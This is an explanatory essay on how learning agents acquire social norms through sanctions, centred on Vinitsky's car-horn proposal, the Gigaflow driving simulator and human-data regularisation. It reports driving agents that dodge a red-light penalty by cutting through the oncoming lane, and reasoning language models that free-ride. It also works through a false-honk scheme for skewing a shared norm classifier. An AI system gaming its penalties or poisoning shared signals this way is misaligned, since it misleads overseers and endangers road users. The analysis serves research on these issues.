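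Preventing unfair norms meets a similar difficulty. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) argue that agents who learn norms from existing behaviour risk perpetuating its unfairness. Their agents receive a reward of 0.4 when an action improves the position of the worst-off agent and lose 0.4 when they pass up a chance to do so. In simulated berry harvests with four agents, the worst-off agent and the group as a whole both did better than in groups of standard learning agents. But each agent had to see how well every other agent was doing, which is close to the information that CNM was designed to keep private.

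Agents can also settle on arbitrary norms without punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used no sanctions. Their three agents inferred norms from each other's actions and had a built-in motive to comply. The agents converged on shared norms, but many were "silly" norms that served no purpose. The researchers think the built-in motive was probably responsible, because it can sustain a useless or harmful norm. CNM's motive to punish seems to have had much the same effect in the groups that chose blue.

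In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) instead gave the group a common reference point by adding an "altar", a visible feature of the environment that encodes which actions the group punishes. Agents can consult the altar instead of each working out the norm from repeated zaps, but someone or something still has to decide what it shows.

Language models have so far responded poorly to punishment in simple public goods games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that reason before they answer tended to free-ride, although they could choose in each round to join a group with sanctions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four could pay to punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Punishment sustains cooperation among people in this game, but it did not increase cooperation among models of any size tested. Agents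 that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, whereas people often retaliate. A program converted the models' free-text punishment decisions into numbers, and errors in that conversion may have affected the result.

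## What does Vinitsky say about releasing many learning systems among people?

Most of what Vinitsky has said on this subject concerns cars. In 2021, he and his co-authors proposed that people and learning machines could hold each other to common norms through everyday sanctions such as honking. In his later work on driving, agents learn to cope with other road users without such sanctions, by training on huge amounts of simulated traffic and, more recently, a little recorded human driving.

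### The car horn as a common channel

Vinitsky and colleagues expect learning machines to spread, because sensors and wireless connections are cheap and because learning on the device can keep users' data private. Competing companies will own many of these machines, including cars that share the road with each other and with human drivers. Each company will want to carry its passengers as quickly as possible, and the resulting congestion slows everyone down. People add to the problem, for example when neighbourhoods redesign their streets so that navigation apps send traffic elsewhere.

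Many known remedies require agents to see each other's rewards, and the paper gives three reasons why this works poorly for road traffic. A company may want to change its cars' reward function without disturbing everyone else's. It may have built that function from private user data, or regard it as a trade secret. Human drivers cannot broadcast their rewards at all.

People can honk at a self-driving car, though, and it can honk back. Customers can leave a one-star review for a human or a automated driver alike. People and machines could therefore sanction each other through the same "API", the interface that programs use to exchange requests. If cars streamed these events to a shared database, a newly arrived car could learn how driving customs differ between cities.

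Vinitsky and his coauthors acknowledge that honks are ambiguous, because drivers also use them to warn of danger. They argue that the context usually makes the meaning clear, and that a driver can remove any doubt with a rude gesture. In their view, the intention behind a single honk matters less than the effect of many honks on how people drive. That is reasonable for people, but a classifier could misinterpret a warning. If someone honks to alert a driver to another car running a red light, the honk is recorded as disapproval of the driver being warned, who had the right of way.

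Silence is ambiguous too, because it counts as approval even when someone is only tolerating the behavior. At ten steps per second, someone who puts up with a tailgater for a minute before honking counts as approving 599 times and disapproving once.

### What the proposal leaves open

The paper does not discuss why a company would make its cars respond to horns. In the experiments, a zap hurt its target whatever the target's designers wanted. A honk does nothing to a self-driving car unless its developer counts honks as a penalty during training. A company could save its passengers time by having its cars ignore honks, while still benefiting from the considerate driving of its competitors' cars. That would be the free-rider problem again, among companies. Bad reviews are more promising, since a company can lose customers because of them.

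The proposal also doesn't specify who may write to the database. The experiments could not test the effect of false reports, because the simulator compiled the list of sanctions, so no agent could report a zap it had not fired. On real roads, false reports could be effective, because the classifier doesn't account for who sent each sanction and gives all honks combined the same weight as all passed-up chances to honk combined.

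Suppose the database holds 10,000 opportunities to honk, half at drivers who merge early and half at drivers who merge at the last moment. Drivers have honked 50 times at each group, so a well-trained classifier outputs 0.5 for both. A company that wants other cars to merge late then adds 20 false honks at early mergers. The output rises to about 0.54 for early mergers and falls to about 0.45 for late ones. Every car that uses the classifier now earns a pseudoreward for honking at early mergers, although only 0.2% of the entries are false.

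The example starts from an exact tie, where a few false honks have the most effect. If honest drivers had honked at late mergers twice as often (100 times against 50), the company would need slightly more than 50 false honks, still only about 0.5% of the record. The list identifies the sender, so whoever runs the database could limit each owner's influence. But a company could programme a large fleet to honk for real, and someone would have to decide when that counts as abuse.

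Vinitsky and colleagues warn that norms can be unfair, and some of the groups they studied settled on a norm that no member preferred. A car that can adapt to a city's customs can also learn its bad habits. If local drivers honk at anyone who stops for pedestrians, the car would learn to honk too and to stop less often, and pedestrians have no similar way to object.

### "Reward with respect to whom"

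By 2025, Vinitsky was describing the difficulty more generally. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, he said that a single agent with a high reward is doing well, but with several agents the question becomes "reward with respect to whom". A poker program can be good only against particular opponents. Games such as Go at least have a best way to play, one that no opponent could beat. Driving among people has no such standard, and nobody has a perfect simulated human to train against.

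The easiest case is a game in which all agents receive the same reward, because none can gain at another's expense. Vinitsky worked on such games with Chao Yu and others in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. He told Interconnects that the PPO algorithm had since also worked well in two-player games with a winner and a loser, and in driving, where every agent has its own reward.

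A good training algorithm does not guarantee that agents will be good partners, even when everyone wants the same thing. Agents trained by self-play, in which they interact with copies of themselves, can develop conventions that work poorly with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that this has happened in the cooperative card game Hanabi. In the interview, Vinitsky gave the example of a fleet of cars that announces each turn and its speed with a code of left and right blinks that the cars would understand but human drivers would not.

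He thinks driving is learnable despite this because laws, institutions and norms leave drivers fairly little freedom. Developers have to supply some of those rules. A stop sign is a human invention, he said, and agents will not discover its meaning by themselves. The rules can be soft, so that a car that has waited too long at a junction starts to edge forward even without the right of way.

Here, the developers write the norms into the reward and the simulator enforces them, whereas the agents in the 2021 paper worked out what was forbidden from each other's sanctions.

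### Gigaflow and its million cars

The interview was mainly about Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. The paper on it, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), has seven equal lead authors, including Vinitsky. The agents trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days. Each simulated world held up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and about a million agents were moving at any one time.

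All the agents used the same neural network, but each acted on what it could observe nearby and collected its own reward. An agent earned reward for reaching its destination and lost it for crashing, running red lights or accelerating too sharply. The researchers gave each agent its own random weights for these rewards and penalties, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent had access to its own weights but not to the other agents' weights or destinations, so it had to prepare for many kinds of driver.

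Some of what the agents learned looks like cooperation. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane, and all the traffic had to merge into it. After 5 billion steps of experience, agents starting in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through. After 100 billion, every agent reliably got through without incident.

In the best-known result, a trained agent drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But for this test, the researchers reduced the random noise in the simulation and set every agent's weights to favour safety. Each car drove among careful copies of itself, which made the traffic about as predictable as possible.

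The tests with unfamiliar traffic are more informative. The agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios based on real recordings, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the agent's fault. But a rule-based program controlled the other vehicles, so this was not a test with people either.

### Does Gigaflow solve the social dilemma?

Sharing a network solves part of the problem, but each copy still learns from its own reward. In the coin game, copies of a single network trained this way would still learn to keep their coins. The interview's introduction therefore goes too far in suggesting that a shared network lets training optimize "a sort of global utility" for the whole population.

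A shared network helps agents settle on the same conventions, which eases the start-up problem. The free-rider problem is mostly absent from Gigaflow's main task because a crash hurts both drivers, so even a selfish agent has good reason to avoid one. Congestion is different because none of the main reward terms penalizes an agent for delaying others. A fleet could therefore have an excellent safety record and still create a traffic jam.

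Gigaflow also doesn't include the rival companies of the 2021 paper, since one developer trained every agent and chose the range of rewards they could have. Vinitsky's doctoral work did address congestion directly, with a field test of 100 vehicles that smoothed out stop-and-go traffic (NYU Tandon, 2025). But those vehicles were following one project's plan, so nobody had to persuade a competitor to join in. Vinitsky also told Interconnects that buses and subways are a much more efficient use of money within cities, so they may be the more practical answer to congestion there.

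Two later studies help show what Gigaflow's success depends on. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), researchers trained driving agents by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, then tested them with copies of themselves and with rule-based traffic. More training alone did not close the performance gap between the two tests. The researchers credit Gigaflow's randomized rewards with producing agents that cope better with other kinds of driver.

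Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, did randomize the rewards, and trained their agents on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. On one standard benchmark, their two models scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. They had far less experience (57 and 630 simulated years) and networks about a tenth of the size, so the comparison says little about the approach itself. The individual failures are more informative:

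- When an agent pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both drivers sometimes braked and then stayed where they were, because neither would resolve the situation.
- Some agents avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected.
- Agents often ignored stop signs on empty roads but usually gave way if another vehicle was coming. Only 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations inspected were cases where the agent failed to stop and created danger.

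The agents were not penalized for passing a stop sign, so the last result fits Vinitsky's remark that the sign's meaning has to come from people. The agents did learn to give way without a rule, presumably because failing to do so leads to crashes. Self-play seems better at teaching courtesies that protect the agent itself than rules whose purpose the agent never experiences.

Vinitsky told Interconnects that simulation offers only limited ways to measure human-level driving. He thought a company could start with a Gigaflow policy on real roads and improve it with the experience it collected there, but he advised against removing the safety driver.

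### A small amount of human driving

Vinitsky is the last author of Cornelisse and Hunt's 2026 paper, which comes from his group at NYU. It describes driving as a game of mixed motives, in which drivers have their own destinations but depend on shared conventions. The researchers gave agents 1 point for reaching their destination and took away 1 for crashing or leaving the road, instead of tuning many reward terms. They then used recordings of human drivers to discourage what they call "alien" conventions.

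They first trained a network to imitate the recordings. Then they trained the driving agents by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitator:

training loss = PPO loss + λ × (difference between the imitator's action probabilities and the agent's)

The constant λ sets how strongly training pushes the agent to act like the imitator. The agent can still act differently where that earns enough reward, and the trained agents drove much better than the imitators.

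Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 new scenarios, where the other road users followed recorded human paths. Thirty minutes of human driving data reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. The rate was 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with thirty, so most of the benefit came from the first half hour. The agents also kept larger gaps, cut in less often and yielded more often at junctions. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scenario, up from 38, which suggests that imitation reduced some of the impatience that self-play had rewarded.

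However, agents trained with 30 minutes of data left the road more often, in 1.4% of these tests compared with 0.6% for agents trained without any. In the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The recorded drivers also could not react to the agents, whereas a real driver might brake for a pushy car or learn to take advantage of a timid one. According to the paper, it is an open question how well the results would carry over to real roads.

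A car company could learn local customs much more easily this way than from a public database of honks, because it needs half an hour of recordings and no agreement with competitors. But recordings show what drivers do, not what others think of it. An agent could learn that people drive too close without learning that anyone objects, so it has no way to tell a useful custom from a bad one.

### Starting cautiously and adapting

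A fixed policy also cannot adjust to the particular people it meets. Vinitsky and Edward Hughes intend to address this in *Adapting to Partners Quickly and Safely in Unforeseen Situations*, a project supported by a grant from Google DeepMind. According to NYU Tandon, they plan to use meta-learning, in which an agent practises with many simulated partners until it becomes good at adapting to new ones. A car would start by driving in a "maximally safe" way and adjust as it learned the unwritten rules of local traffic.

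This brings back the 2021 paper's idea of cars that learn local customs after their release, without requiring a shared record of sanctions. The announcement mentions the risk that agents will reinforce biases or make unsafe decisions as they infer what people want. The team plans to add safety checks and test the agents in simulations with human participants, but the announcement reports no results.

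Starting cautiously could also cause problems. Other drivers may discover that a new car always gives way and cut in front of it, which would put the car in the position of the lone cooperator in a social dilemma. Two cautious cars could each wait for the other, like the stalled drivers in the Tartu study. And if several companies released adaptive cars at once, each car would be adjusting to others that were still changing.

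### Language models

These arguments are mainly about cars and robots, although Vinitsky also mentions AI "copilots" in workplaces in his statement in the grant announcement. In the 2025 interview, he called himself "not super familiar" with self-play among language models. He found it odd for models to use self-play to refine what they already know, but he found it exciting for models to learn new tasks together and was doing some work on that. He also called agents that collaborate well with people and other AI systems a "very underrated" subject. When the interviewer brought up language models with separate goals meeting on the web, Vinitsky said it would be fun and weird but did not suggest how to make them cooperate.

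The 2021 proposal would not transfer easily to such models today. It depends on agents learning from sanctions against others, and in the *NormGym* tests even leading models from 2026 learned little from seeing other agents sanctioned.
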